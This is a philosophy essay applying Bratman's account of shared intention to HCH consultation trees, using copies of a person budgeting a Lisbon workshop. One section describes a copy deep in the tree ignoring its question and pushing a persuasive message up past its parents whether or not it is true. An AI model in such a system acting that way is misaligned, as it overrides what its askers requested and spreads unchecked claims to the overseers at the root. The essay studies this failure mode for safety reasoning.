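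Bratman also thinks there is a default in favour of keeping an earlier policy, as long as the agent trusts the way she arrived at it. The copy remembers arriving at it, so it should have that trust. But he says a clear present preference normally overrides this default, because holding to a policy regardless would be "policy worship". So Hugh's copies have weaker grounds than Hugh himself for keeping his rule when it is inconvenient. They may keep it anyway because they care about whoever asked, but then their reason is that care rather than the earlier policy. A pressure that moves one copy to drop the rule will probably move other copies in the same position, since they are all like Hugh.

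### What lasts and what starts afresh

A copy ten levels down a tree is still one step from Hugh on Sunday, because it gets the rule from his memory and not from the copy above it. In a relay, by contrast, the twentieth worker is nineteen handovers from the first worker's plan. If each copy had a 5 per cent chance of dropping the rule, a copy at the bottom would be as likely to have it as the root. If the copies dropped it independently, there would be about a 74 per cent chance that all six kept it.

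So the general part of the plan lasts as long as the tree does. The rest starts afresh in each workspace. On Sunday Hugh had never heard of the workshop, so nothing in his memory concerns Lisbon. The venue copy forms its intention to compare two prices after it reads its question, and that intention ends with the copy. The copy even has to guess "what the asker needs", since its question doesn't mention a budget.

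Something similar happens within one life. Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, gives the example of a law student who changes her specialism from criminal law to tort. She keeps her plan to earn a law degree but changes her plan for how to earn it. Her case differs from the tree's because she gave up a plan she had, whereas the tree never contained a plan about Lisbon for the copies to inherit.

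For persistence interdependence, Ana's intention must last and must also depend on Ben's. All six copies have Hugh's rule, but if the meals copy dropped it, the venue copy would carry on as before. Their rules agree because they have a common cause. Hugh could try to fix this on Sunday by adding "as long as the others do so too" to the rule, but a copy in a one-shot tree can't find out what its siblings do. At most, it could notice that a child's answer came without assumptions.

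### Workers with a prepared method

How much a copy brings with it depends on how we picture the person in the tree. The alignment researcher William Saunders argues that people who expect HCH to be safe often have an incomplete picture. They imagine Bob, hired online, who reads a question, thinks briefly, and then asks a question of his own or answers. Because Bob means well and reasons like a human, they expect the tree to do the same. Saunders finds it hard to trust that this would keep working as the tree grows, because Bob might accidentally hand control to an unsafe process.

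In the setups Saunders prefers, a team led by Alice has worked on the method beforehand. The team might write out 100 million possible queries, each with its sub-questions and some code to combine the answers, so that the "human" is just a lookup in this table. Or it might write a manual on how to break questions down, test it on many people and give it to Bob, who studies it carefully. Bob is then a compressed version of the table. Saunders compares him to someone who has learnt German and so doesn't need a list of every ten-word English sentence with its translation.

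A commenter objected that this gives up one of the attractions of Christiano's approach, because safety would again depend on researchers foreseeing and solving every problem in advance. Saunders partly agreed, but pointed out that a person with a manual can still notice a typo in a question and answer it correctly, where a table would fail.

The table has no intentions. Bob brings his good character and habits, and if he has a manual, he also brings general intentions about how to handle whole classes of questions. Millgram gives a reason to doubt that such intentions are his own. He says that at some universities the honour code obliges teachers to treat a student as innocent until a board has ruled, and a teacher may follow this faithfully while sure that the student cheated. The policy controls what she does, but she acts on a belief she doesn't hold. Bob may follow the manual in the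 same way, because he is paid to.

That doesn't disqualify him, since Bratman lets participants in a shared activity have quite different reasons for taking part. But it probably affects what Bob does when the manual doesn't cover a question. If Hugh wrote the manual himself on Sunday, his copies know why each rule is there and can extend it sensibly.

### One Hugh or six copies

Shared intention needs at least two participants. If the copies are all the same person, Hugh, then one man is doing six things and has nobody to share an intention with.

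In *Personal Identity* (1971), Parfit discusses an operation in which surgeons put the two halves of one man's brain into two bodies, so that two people wake up with his memories. He considers the reply that one person has survived as both. In *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, he observes that a division seems to involve three people, the original and the two who result. Counted that way, the Lisbon example has seven people, including the one who made the rule but does no work on the budget.

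Bratman's own theory offers a more useful way to count the agents. Suppose the travel copy assumes that the 80 euros a night for a bed include breakfast, and the meals copy includes breakfast in its 45 euros a day. A single planner who assumed both would be inconsistent and open to criticism. But neither copy has made a mistake, since neither can see the other's assumption. Norms of consistency apply separately to each copy's plans, so for planning purposes there are six agents, even if all of them are Hugh on some theory of personal identity. Hinchman's *What On Earth Was I Thinking* (2017) draws a distinction that supports this count, between whether the same person is there throughout an action and whether the action is a single performance. Even if Hugh is there throughout, the copies' work may not be a single performance.

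In his 2000 article *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency*, Bratman writes that we see ourselves as agents who persist over time and who begin, develop and complete projects. Plans and policies help make this true, because today's plan refers back to yesterday's and forward to tomorrow's. These ties are in the spirit of John Locke's view that psychological connections make someone the same person over time. Millgram describes these policies as a kind of spine running through a person's life.

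In the 2017 essay, Bratman goes further and argues that when someone governs her life over time, she is in a sense acting "together" with herself. His example is close to Hugh's situation. A man expects to be short of time at an interview in the evening, so in the afternoon he decides on a strategy for certain questions. Bratman then looks for a counterpart to each condition on shared intention:

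- In the afternoon the man intends to use the strategy by way of his evening intention to use it, and in the evening he intends to follow through on the afternoon's decision. The two intentions interlock.
- He intends the details he fills in at the interview to fit those he has already settled, so the subplans mesh.
- His afternoon intention depends on his expecting to keep to it, and he may know in the evening that he wouldn't have the intention if he hadn't formed it earlier. This is a partial counterpart to persistence interdependence.
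- At both times he expects to succeed if the intention lasts, and all of this is open to him through memory and expectation.

Bratman doesn't claim that a person's earlier and later selves are literally separate agents. The afternoon self can influence the evening self but not the reverse, whereas Ana and Ben can each influence the other. Bratman also rejects the idea of a bargain between the selves, because the earlier one won't be around to respond if the later one breaks it. The closest social parallel he offers is several generations building a cathedral.

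Hugh on Sunday and the hotel copy on Monday fit this description well. Hugh expects the copy to apply his rule, the copy remembers the rule and applies it, and the copy's plan for its question fits the rule. The same is true of Hugh and each of the other five copies.

But the travel copy and the meals copy aren't related to each other in that way. Neither comes earlier than the other in Hugh's life, remembers the other's decisions, or expects to carry out or hand on what the other has begun. Each is connected to Hugh, but that doesn't connect them to each other. Two masons who follow the same dead architect's drawings are both continuing his project, but if they have never heard of each other, it would be odd to say that they are acting together.

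In an ordinary life, separate plans also meet at a later stage. On Wednesday, someone can remember what she planned on Monday for her job and on Tuesday for her holiday, and notice that the two clash. Bratman uses this later standpoint when he says that a plan often extends to "plan's end", a time when the agent looks back on what she did. Whether she would then regret sticking to a decision affects whether sticking to it counts as governing herself. Sibling copies share no such later stage, because their work meets only in the parent, which isn't a later stage of either of them. The root reads "16,800" and "5,400" but doesn't remember assuming anything about breakfast. If the copies state the assumption, as Hugh's rule requires, the root may catch the clash, but only by reading their two reports.

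A child isn't a later stage of its parent either, since it doesn't remember the parent's decision to ask. Its memories go back to Sunday without passing through the parent. The tree of questions, where the hotel copy is under the venue copy and the venue copy is under the root, therefore has a different shape from the tree of remembered lives, where all six branch directly from Hugh.

Tenenbaum (2021), in *On self-governance over time*, doubts that Bratman's notion of governing oneself over time can support norms of rationality in the way Bratman wants. The comparison with copies doesn't depend on who is right, because it uses only the structure of the connections.

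### Counting copies when the tree reuses answers

Suppose the travel copy and the hotel copy each ask a child, in the same words, what a Lisbon hotel charges for a night. The tree then has eight copies. Ought points out that a system can avoid such repeated work by caching. It saves every response with the workspace that produced it, and checks the saved responses before calling a worker. With caching, one copy answers the question, its reply goes to both parents, and the tree has seven copies.

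Caching would not change the answers in the ideal HCH, because the definition assigns one answer to each question. In Vaniver's example, one copy would prove the lemma instead of thousands. But two human workers might give different prices when asked the same question, and caching would give everyone who asks later the first price, good or bad. It would also remove any chance of a second worker catching an error.

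If intentions belong to actual stretches of thinking, the number of participants in a joint activity depends on how the engineers save money, strange as that seems. A worker has an intention while she thinks about hotel prices, but a system that fetches her saved answer has none, like the lookup table. It is therefore better to count only the calls that a copy actually worked through. The shared copy has two askers, who may need different things, but it can't tell them apart, or even tell that there are two.

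Caching can reuse a copy's decision in more cases if she made it without seeing the data. Suppose she has to find the cost of meals for a hidden number of people, and decides to ask for the price per head and then have someone multiply. Ought's system can reuse that decision for any number of people, such as a conference of 400 a year later. Her decision then works rather like a policy, since it applies to every case of a certain kind. But she never adopted it as one, and she finished before the conference organisers asked anything.

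### When the copies are language models

A language model produces text from what it learnt in training, and that training is the closest thing its copies have to Hugh's past, though it includes no Sunday on which one person makes up his mind. Every call runs the same trained model, so every copy starts with the same habits, such as listing its assumptions. Developers sometimes write down what those habits should be, as Anthropic does in its constitution for its Claude models. An instruction at the top of every workspace serves the same purpose as Hugh's rule or Alice's manual, and each copy reads it for the first time.

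A trained habit may not be an intention, even though engineers also call it a policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever determines which action a system takes in each situation, and nobody has to have decided on it. Developers usually stop changing a model before they put it to use, so its habits last through the whole tree. But a habit that can't change during the work is different from a decision that someone could reconsider and doesn't. Better evidence of a policy in Bratman's sense would come from the workspace, for instance if a model short of room considered leaving out its assumptions but kept them because of the instruction.

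Perhaps this holds models to a standard that people don't meet. *Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026), a conference abstract, criticises Bratman by drawing on reinforcement learning, which cognitive scientists use to model how people and animals choose. It disputes his claims that forming an intention comes before planning, ends deliberation, and shifts the agent's thinking from ends to means. The abstract concerns human agency and makes no claim about trees of models. If it is right, though, a copy can keep revising its aim as answers come in and still act as a human planner would.

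A common instruction is also easier to change than a common past. Hugh's copies all wake with the same rule because they remember the same Sunday. A developer can give the travel copy one instruction and the meals copy another, or rewrite both between calls, and neither copy would remember the earlier version.

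## Whether each copy intends that the whole tree succeed

Hugh's rule gives every copy a general intention to answer what its asker needs. Bratman's first condition is harder to meet, because it requires Ana to intend that she and Ben travel to Boston, which includes Ben's part as well as her own. In the Lisbon tree, each copy would similarly have to intend that the six copies together produce a correct answer to the user's question. The meals copy has never seen that question. Whether it can still intend the tree's success depends on how we describe that intention.

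### Describing J without cooperation

J has to be described as neutrally as the trip to Boston was, or the account would be circular. This rules out the obvious description, that the copies work together on the user's question.

Bratman (2008), in *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, notes that Searle may take this circle as a sign that we need a primitive idea of shared intention. Bratman instead looks for a description of the joint activity that doesn't already assume shared intention. For example, two friends walk down Fifth Avenue while a stranger happens to keep pace beside them. In one sense all three are walking together, and each friend can intend that the two of them walk together in that sense. The remaining conditions must then distinguish the friends from the stranger.

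The circle is easy to miss in consultation trees because saying that the root delegates the venue to a child suggests that the child has taken the job on. "Help" and "consult" have a similar effect. A thin description mentions only what the copies write in their workspaces, which is a question from one copy and a correct reply from another. It would also fit a copy that filled in its workspace purely to amuse itself. Bratman accepts that a thin description can't fully capture some activities, such as having a conversation. He suggests, following Christopher Kutz, that people who already share simple intentions can use the idea of sharing an intention to form more complicated ones. A single question and answer is about the shortest possible conversation, so the thin description leaves out little.

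### What a child could intend

Suppose J is a correct answer to the user's question. Only the root has read that question, so only the root can intend J under that description. The venue copy might guess that somebody is planning an event, but the question it received would fit a wedding as well as a workshop.

Even the root may intend only to answer the user itself, using figures it expects to receive. For Bratman, someone who intends that *we* act also intends the other person's contribution, rather than treating it as an expected precondition to which she adds "the finishing touch". She is therefore disposed to help if the other person needs it and she can do so with little effort. The root can help up to the moment it asks, for instance by adding that the price should include tax. After that it can do nothing for the venue copy, and it never learns that the hotel and university copies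 exist. So the root can intend that the tree succeed, but it has only a vague idea of who else is involved and few ways to help them do their parts.

J could instead be a much smaller aim, that the asker gets a correct figure for what it asked about. This is close to Ought's instruction to be helpful to whoever asked. Ought keeps the aim this local because it is easy to describe what a worker should do when it can affect the rest of the tree only through its parent. The description would become less clear if the worker's edits could change work in distant branches.

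Every copy can intend that at least one exchange it takes part in succeed. The tree has five exchanges: the root asks the venue, travel and meals copies, and the venue copy asks the hotel and university copies. But each exchange is a different J. The hotel copy intends that the venue copy get a hotel price, the meals copy intends that the root get a price for food, and neither intention covers the workshop.

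An instruction to be helpful doesn't guarantee the intention, either. Bratman considers two people in *two faces of our idea of acting together* who agree to walk to the bank, though each intends not to follow through. He thinks neither intends that they walk there, so they lack shared intention in his sense, though each may still owe the other something under the agreement. A worker who accepts Ought's instruction and then types the first number that comes to mind is in much the same position.

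Every copy could also intend a J in which the tree correctly answers whatever its root was asked, even if the copy doesn't know the question. Hugh knew on Sunday that trees have a root, so his copies know it too. People have intentions like this. A wartime courier, for example, may intend that an operation succeed without having been told what it is.

But this intention would barely change what the venue copy does. On Bratman's account, someone who intends something has to work out how to achieve it and rule out options that conflict with it. The only means the copy knows of is to answer its own question well, which it already meant to do, and about the only option the intention rules out is sabotage. Hugh might also hesitate to intend that the tree succeed whatever the user asked. He wouldn't intend it if the user had asked how to poison a reservoir, for example. His copies would presumably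 intend it only on condition that they would approve of the user's question, and a child has no way to check that.

### Who "we" are

In Bratman's construction, my intention that we travel to Boston includes some specification of who I take "we" to be. The venue copy could list its own two children and whoever asked it, but it couldn't list the travel and meals copies. His 2008 draft allows a looser specification. Someone in a park may intend that "those of us in this part of the park", or enough of them, run towards a plane that has crashed, without knowing who is there. A copy could likewise mean every copy whose work goes into the same final answer. That phrase doesn't presuppose a shared intention, so using it doesn't make the account circular again.

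The man in the park can see that other people are there, but the venue copy can't be sure that any copy is above it, since a user could have typed its question. By the definition of HCH, M(Q) depends only on Q, so a copy at the top and a copy nine levels down must give the same answer to the same question, and neither can necessarily work out its position from the question. If the travel copy, which consults nobody, were a root, its "we" would cover only itself.

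A copy can often make a good guess about its place in the tree. In Ought's example, 10,000 of the 10,101 people are at the bottom, so someone who knew only that she was in that tree could be about 99 per cent sure that she was at the bottom. Ought also suggests giving each workspace a budget of further calls, from which a parent allots a portion to each child. A worker with a budget of zero knows that her branch stops with her, but she could also be the root if the user paid for only one call. A worker with a budget of 500 might be the root of a small tree or somewhere in the middle of a large one. Despite this uncertainty, a worker can intend something about the group, but she can't say who is in it or whether it has more than one member.

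### Interlock and the number of pairs

Interlock requires each participant to intend that J come about partly through the other's intention. Copies plausibly meet this condition within a single exchange. When the root asks about a room for 40 people, it doesn't say that the room is for a meeting. It relies on the child to work that out and to want to give it what it needs, so its plan depends on the child's intention. The child mentions tax because it supposes that the asker intends to use the figure.

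Relying on an intention is weaker than intending that it be effective, though. Bratman's stranger on Fifth Avenue may expect the man beside him to walk because the man intends to, and plan around that, but might prefer to push him along if he were strong enough. The root may be a little like the stranger, since a saved answer of 6,000 from an earlier tree would serve it just as well as fresh work by a copy. It seems fair to say the intentions interlock when the question leaves something to the child's judgement, because the root then has a reason to want a child that intends to help. There is much less reason to say so when a parent asks only for 45 × 40 × 3.

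The intentions of sibling copies don't interlock at all. Rachar's *Conditional Intentions and Shared Agency* (2023) compares ordinary commodity traders with a group of price-fixers who make exactly the same trades. Each group's trades produce a price, but only the price-fixers aim at it. The travel copy and the meals copy resemble the ordinary traders. Their figures of 16,800 and 5,400 go into a total of 28,200 that neither aims at, and neither copy's plan mentions the other.

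We can count how far interlock could reach. In the Lisbon tree, questions join 5 of the 15 pairs, because every copy except the root has exactly one parent. In the same way, a tree of n copies has n − 1 joined pairs out of n(n − 1)/2, and the share of pairs that a question joins is

(n − 1) ÷ (n(n − 1)/2) = 2/n,

whatever the shape of the tree. That is a third of the pairs in the Lisbon example and about one in 5,050 in Ought's tree of 10,101. In the tree of 1.1 billion copies that cousin_it asked about, it is one in more than 500 million. For a group, Bratman wants each member to intend that the activity go by way of the intentions of each of the others. Only a tree of two copies can achieve that through its questions alone.

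Overlapping pairs of copies that each share an intention may not be enough for the whole tree to share one. A baker relies on a miller and the miller relies on a farmer, but it would be odd to say that the baker and the farmer share an intention to make bread.

Hugh could also try to cover all 15 pairs on Sunday by resolving that every copy's intention to do its part should help to answer the root's question. All the copies' intentions would then interlock, but only on paper. The point of interlock is that each person fits her plans to the others' as those develop, and a copy can't do that if it can't see what its siblings are doing.

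### Whether a copy can settle what the tree does

Velleman gives a sharper form of the objection that people can intend only what is up to them. He starts from Bratman's distinction between having a goal and having a plan. Someone can aim at both a research fellowship and a visiting professorship in the same year, even if she knows she can't hold both, because the institutions will decide which she gets. But she can't rationally plan to hold both. A plan settles a question, and people can settle only what is up to them.

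Velleman argued that two people about to lift a heavy sofa can't both intend, in the strict sense, that "we" lift it. If one of them settles whether the sofa will leave the ground, nothing remains for the other to settle. Each can settle whether to lift his own end, but then they have two different intentions that happen to yield one result. Velleman did allow that a boss can intend what "we" will do, if the others will do whatever he tells them.

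The root is in something like the boss's position. If Hugh's copies reliably answer when asked, the root can settle that one of them will price the venue by asking it to. The meals copy can settle whether it sends 5,400, but not whether the root adds the figure correctly or sends the user any answer. It can have the root's success as a goal, just as the applicant has the fellowship as a goal. If a copy can intend only what is up to it, the meals copy can't intend that success.

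Bratman's reply from interdependence, in its 2008 version, is that Ana can intend the joint trip if it is common knowledge between her and Ben that each believes three things:

- both of them intend the trip;
- each one's intention will last only while he or she continues to know that the other's does;
- they will travel, as a result, if and only if they both intend it.

In that case, neither takes the decision away from the other. Velleman left his objection in print but added a footnote conceding that Bratman had refuted it. He still complained, more modestly, that talk of intentions about what "we" do restates the problem of sharing a decision without solving it, although Bratman had now shown that the problem can be solved in that form.

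Gilbert objects by imagining a buyer, Dee, who wants human-like creatures that can carry a heavy table up her steps and compares two firms' offers. The Bratman firm's creatures have intentions that last if and only if their partners' do. Dee notices that any of them can still change its mind and walk off, and she wants some protection against that. The Gilbert firm offers creatures bound by a joint commitment that none of them can cancel alone. Gilbert's objection seems right as far as it goes, because interdependent intentions can collapse together as easily as they can last together.

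In a one-shot tree, a copy can't change its mind after it sends its answer. This would reassure Dee about the child copies, but it also means the tree fails Bratman's condition.

### The child ends too soon

In the ideal tree, time stops for the root while a child works. Suppose the root asks the venue question in its fourth minute. The venue copy spends 15 minutes on the question, sends back 6,000 and ends, and for the root it is still the fourth minute. In the sixth minute the root decides that the user's question isn't worth answering and drops it. Persistence interdependence would require the venue copy's intention to lapse as well, but the venue copy has already ended. The root couldn't have dropped the question while the venue copy was working, because the root's intention can't change while a child exists.

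The root also depends on the venue copy to some extent. If the venue copy gives up and replies that it can't say, the root may give up too, or it may guess a figure and carry on.

In a tree, a child forms its intention only when a parent asks. Bratman is explicit that his condition concerns how long intentions last, not how they begin, and he thinks it would be puzzling if each person's intention could begin only once the other's had. The tree therefore lacks the dependence he requires, because a child's intention depends on its parent's only for its start.

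People who have finished their share of a job can usually go on intending that the job succeed. A participant in ISOS's *The 12th biennal collective intentionality conference* (2020), a meeting on the philosophy of joint action, compares this with putting a cup under a tap and turning it on, after which there is nothing left to do while the cup fills. A friend who has posted all the invitations can keep intending that the two of you hold the party, and can drop that intention if you drop yours. A copy has no such period after it sends its answer.

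It might be enough that the travel copy is disposed to stop if the event is called off. Bratman describes each intention as "set to persist" if and only if the other does, and one of his grounds for this is that the trip would be no fun alone. The travel copy's intention may work this way, since a helpful person doesn't finish pricing flights for an event she knows is off. But nobody can tell the travel copy that the event is off, and Bratman's reply to Velleman relies on each person *continuing to know* that the other still intends the trip. His other grounds are weaker here because, although the root needs the travel copy's answer, the travel copy can price flights whatever anyone else does, and the copies can't exchange promises.

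A child copy that wrongly believed in the interdependence could perhaps intend that the whole tree succeed. In the 2008 draft, Bratman uses each person's *belief* in the interdependence to explain how she can intend the joint act. He then adds that the belief is true, so that the conditions are robust and nobody acts in error. But Hugh's copies know how the tree works, so they wouldn't hold the false belief.

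The tree may still have a shared intention, because Bratman claims only that his conditions are sufficient, which leaves room for shared intentions without the interdependence. If another construction did the same job, he would ask which makes better sense of how people act together. Ludwig's people with a poor chance of success seemed to act together although their intentions didn't depend on each other. But they all intended the same joint act, and there is no J with any detail in it that all six copies intend.

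### Conditional intentions made on Sunday

Rachar defends a different kind of interdependence, which suits copies better. In his account, people who act together each have an intention of the form "I intend that we J, if you intend likewise". This also solves the puzzle about the sofa, because each person settles the matter only on the condition that the other intends likewise.

Suppose I have an intention only if you have one, and you have yours only if I have mine. The philosopher Abraham Roth points out that I then intend to act if I intend to act, which decides nothing. Vaniver found the same problem in HCH when Hugh passes every question on unchanged. Rachar avoids it by putting the condition inside what I intend. I already have the intention, and it becomes active when your matching intention exists and I take it to exist.

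Hugh could adopt a conditional intention on Sunday: "I intend that we correctly answer whatever the root was asked, if the other copies intend likewise." On Monday every copy remembers it word for word. Between separate people, the word "likewise" makes such intentions circular. Mine refers to yours, which refers back to mine, so neither can be fully spelled out. Rachar follows Velleman in answering that the two intentions only have to match, including in what they leave unspecified. The copies' intentions match as closely as any could. Each copy can also assume that the condition holds, because it knows that the others remember the same Sunday. The copies could do all this without exchanging a message, whereas they could not achieve persistence interdependence.

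Rachar also has a better description of what happens when the root drops the task. A nurse intends to change a patient's drip tomorrow if the patient is still alive. If she killed the patient, her intention would become moot rather than be carried out. Likewise, if the root gives up in its sixth minute, the joint plan behind the 6,000 euro figure becomes moot. The venue copy hasn't failed, because it did its part while the condition held.

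But once the intention is active, it should change what each copy does. My intention can't succeed without yours, so according to Rachar, means-end coherence commits me to either monitoring yours or dropping mine. The meals copy can't monitor anyone. It has just felt tempted to send its figure without explanation and can guess that others feel the same, so it can't easily reply that a group of short-lived copies of one man needs little monitoring. Like the blank cheque, the conditional intention doesn't change how a copy works on its own question.

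### The copy that ignores its question

A copy could still take the blank cheque seriously. In the debate over problem factorisation (splitting a hard problem among many workers), one critic of HCH imagines a copy far down the tree that ignores its question and instead replies that whoever asked the question at the top urgently needs to know something, and adds an argument. The parent finds the argument convincing and passes it up, as does the next copy.

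Suppose the university copy in the Lisbon tree reasons that anyone who wants a room for 40 is planning an event. It remembers reading about a coming ban on large gatherings, so instead of giving a price it replies, "Whoever is at the top needs to know about the ban. Please pass this on." If the venue copy passes on only the warning, the root has a figure of 22,200 euros for travel and meals but none for the room.

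The university copy's intention that the tree succeed now works as an intention should. It leads the copy to consider means to that end and to rule out answering the question about rooms. If the ban is real and applies to workshops, the user is better off. But the university copy can't check whether the ban applies, because it doesn't know about the workshop.

Another participant in the debate doubted that problems from human organisations carry over to HCH, because copies of one person don't have different interests as people in organisations do. The critic answered that good intentions don't help, because the messages that reach the top are the ones people find persuasive enough to pass on, whether or not they are true.

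The effect can be large. In a tree with ten levels, a message from the bottom has to get past eight copies to reach the root. If each copy passes it on with a probability of one half, independently of the others, it arrives once in 256 times. A more gripping message that each copy passes on nine times in ten arrives 43 per cent of the time, or about 110 times as often. Neither figure depends on whether the message is true. If there are a billion copies at the bottom and only one in a million sends such a message, that is still about a thousand messages. The eight copies in between are all Hugh, so they probably won't decide independently, and an argument that fools one of them is likely to fool the rest.

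A copy that aims to help its asker can do better by sending the price of the room and adding a line about the ban. The venue copy then has the figure it asked for and can decide whether the warning matters, and the root, which knows about the workshop, can decide with more information. This is a practical reason to aim a copy's help at its parent, beyond Ought's point that such an aim is easy to describe.

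The narrow aim has a drawback too, as the triple-counted YouTube views showed. Ought worries about the same kind of failure, in which every worker does her best with what she can see and nobody makes a visible mistake, but the overall result is still wrong. A worker who cared about the company's revenue might have caught the triple counting if somebody had told her that the views were supposed to produce revenue. In a one-shot tree, she would know this only if her parent had included it in the question.

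## Whether the copies' plans fit together

Whether a parent can use its children's answers together also depends on what it writes in its questions. So far the Lisbon copies have only looked up prices, so they have had little to disagree about. Suppose the user now asks for a plan that keeps the workshop within 30,000 euros. The plan has to cover the room, travel to Lisbon and lodging for 40 people, and food. The children now have to make choices, and those choices can conflict.

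### Three sound plans and one budget

Bratman's test for mesh, in his 2014 book, is whether "it is possible that all of these sub-plans taken together be successfully executed" (quoted in Butterfill's lecture notes, *Joint Action*).

Suppose the root hands out the three jobs without mentioning money. The venue copy picks a conference hotel with a technician for 12,000 euros. The travel copy allows each guest 170 euros for a flight and 60 a night for three nights, which comes to 350 per guest and 14,000 in total. The meals copy plans lunches at the venue and a dinner out every evening for 7,000. Each plan is sensible given the question its copy received, but together they cost 33,000 euros.

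No two of these plans clash, because the user could pay for any pair. The room and travel come to 26,000 euros, the travel and meals to 21,000, and the room and meals to 19,000. All three together exceed the limit, but only the root can add them up. Bratman uses the case of two friends who intend to go to New York together, one by car and the other by train. Either friend would see the problem on hearing the other's plan. But the venue copy would see nothing wrong even if it heard the travel copy's plan, because it doesn't know the limit or the price of the meals.

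Whether the copies' plans clash depends on what each plan includes. If the venue copy plans only to compare some hotels and write a reply, and the meals copy plans only to do some multiplication and write a reply, both can succeed in separate workspaces whatever lunch costs. The only thing they might compete for is a limited supply of further calls, which their parent divides in advance. A consultation tree would then pass the test for mesh almost automatically. But a copy that follows Hugh's rule is trying to give its asker something useful, so its plan succeeds only if the asker can afford the room it recommends. If the plans include that aim, the three can't all succeed.

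None of the children is being irrational, just as neither copy was when both budgeted for the same breakfast. The computer scientists Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, make it an axiom that an agent can't hold two intentions that it believes to conflict. In their example, Kate and Dan are cooking dinner and own one lasagna pan. Once Kate knows that Dan intends to make lasagna, she can't intend to make spinach squares, which need the same pan, so she makes mushroom puffs. If she doesn't know about the lasagna, the axiom doesn't rule out the spinach squares. Grosz and Kraus accept that such hidden conflicts can arise in their model, because partners need not know each other's plans in full.

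### Shares of the budget

The root can prevent the clash by writing a share of the budget into each question. It allows the venue copy at most 9,000 euros, the travel copy 15,000 and the meals copy 6,000, for a total of 30,000. The venue copy then picks a plainer hotel at 8,500, and the meals copy drops a dinner, which brings its plan to 5,800. The travel copy returns the same plan, at 14,000. The total is 28,300 euros, so the plans mesh.

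The travel copy made the same plan in both trees, but its plan meshed with the others only in the second, because the other copies planned differently there. Whether the plans fit together depends on the root's arithmetic. If the root mistakenly gives out shares of 12,000, 14,000 and 7,000 euros, the plans again cost 3,000 euros too much, even though every child keeps to its limit.

The participants must intend that their plans fit together, so it is not enough that the plans happen to fit. Bratman gives the example of someone who intends to trick his friend into taking the train, although the friend intends to drive. The trickster intends that they both go, and that they go partly because the friend intends to, but he would rather bypass his friend's plan than fit in with it.

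The root plainly intends the copies' plans to mesh, since it chose the shares so that the plans would fit. But anyone dividing one budget among three purchases would do the same. The ordinary norm that a single person's plans be consistent is enough to explain the choice.

This intention is harder to find in a child. A copy of Hugh that reads "at most 9,000 euros" may guess that the rest of the money is for something else, but the question would look the same if 9,000 were the user's whole budget. Suppose the venue copy finds a much better room for 9,200. If it intended its plan to mesh with the others, it would want to know whether they could spare 200 euros. The meals copy has exactly that much left, but the venue copy can't ask. It can turn the room down, or mention it and leave the decision to the root. Either way, it is keeping to a spending limit, which people do every day without knowing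 what the limit is for.

Fixed shares also have a cost. Suppose the cheapest acceptable room costs 6,000 euros, the cheapest travel 13,000 and the cheapest meals 5,000. The whole workshop then costs at least 24,000, which leaves 6,000 to spare. Write m for these minimum costs and s for the shares. The root's method works only if

s₁ + s₂ + s₃ ≤ 30,000, and m₁ ≤ s₁, m₂ ≤ s₂ and m₃ ≤ s₃.

The root has to choose the shares before it knows the minimum costs. If it gives each child 10,000 euros, the travel copy will report that nobody can arrange the travel for that amount, although the user could afford the workshop. Three people planning it together would move some money from the room to the flights.

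People may intend their plans to mesh and still lack a shared intention. Butterfill describes two people who intend different joint activities. Each intends that their own activity proceed through meshing subplans, and all of this is common knowledge between them. Their plans can mesh if there is some way for both to carry out what they intend. Butterfill treats this as a counterexample to Bratman's claim that his conditions are sufficient. The copies resemble these two people because each intends that a different exchange go well. The root's shares make the plans for those exchanges fit together, but they don't give the copies one activity that all of them intend.

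### Who adjusts to whom

Bratman described shared cooperative activity in a 1992 paper. *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity* (Hoffman, 2003) lists the three features Bratman requires: mutual responsiveness, commitment to the joint activity, and commitment to mutual support. The copies have already done badly on the second, since the children don't know what the joint activity is.

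Bratman later said that mutual responsiveness requires participants to adjust both their intentions and their actions. Two soldiers fighting to the death do this too, but not to keep a joint activity on course. Hoffman points out that people can adjust to changes only if someone communicates them and someone notices.

The root and the venue copy each adjust to the other once. The venue copy fits its plan to the root's question, and the root fits its next step to the venue copy's answer. The adjustment stops there because the venue copy never learns how the root responded to its plan. Sibling copies that receive their questions at the same time don't adjust to each other at all.

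The root can improve on this by asking the children one at a time, which has no drawback in the ideal tree. It asks about the room first and learns that the room costs 12,000 euros. It then tells the travel copy that 18,000 is left for travel and food. The travel copy plans to spend 14,000, which leaves 4,000 for meals, but the meals copy can't feed everyone for less than 5,000. If the root had limited the travel copy to 13,000, the guests could have had a technician, dawn flights and sandwiches for a total of exactly 30,000.

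In this arrangement, later children adjust to earlier ones through the root, but not the other way round. The venue copy's expensive room caused the budget squeeze, yet the venue copy is the only child that never has to change anything. Two friends planning the workshop would have reconsidered the room.

### Settling a clash with a fresh copy

A shared intention gives friends a framework for bargaining, so if one wants to drive to New York and the other wants to take the train, they can argue about how to get there. The root has plans for 33,000 euros but nobody to bargain with, because the copies that wrote the plans have ended.

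The root can paste the three plans into a new question and ask a fresh copy where to save 3,000 euros. The fresh copy replaces the conference hotel with one that costs 9,000 euros.

The first venue copy may have had a good reason for its choice. Perhaps the cheaper hotel's room has pillars that hide the screen from half the seats. If the first copy wrote this down, as Hugh's rule about stating assumptions encourages, the fresh copy can take it into account. Otherwise the reason is lost, and some guests won't be able to see the screen. In a real bargain, someone who hears that the others want to drop her hotel can bring up a point she hadn't thought worth mentioning earlier.

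Copies also have less need to bargain than friends do. The driver and the train traveller want different things, while Hugh's copies mostly want the same things and differ in what they have read. A single copy that reads all three plans and chooses one might do as well as a negotiation, or better. But that copy would be choosing alone, among plans whose authors no longer exist. The root could instead show all three plans to three fresh copies and have each defend one. That would look more like bargaining, but each copy would be defending a plan it hadn't made, and the root would still decide.

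### Cooperation planned in advance

People can cooperate without adjusting to each other as they go if they adjusted beforehand. According to an unsigned online summary of Bratman's 1992 paper *Shared Cooperative Activity*, people may settle a joint activity in advance or build it up as they go, but the three features must be present either way.

Suppose Ana and Ben spend Sunday planning a dinner. Ben gives up his idea of a roast because Ana needs the oven, and Ana moves the meal to eight because Ben works late. On Monday each cooks at home without phoning the other, and they carry the dishes to the table. They are carrying out a plan that each changed to suit the other, though an observer on Monday would see two people cooking alone. They would presumably phone if an oven broke, so they may still be responsive to each other even though nothing calls for a response.

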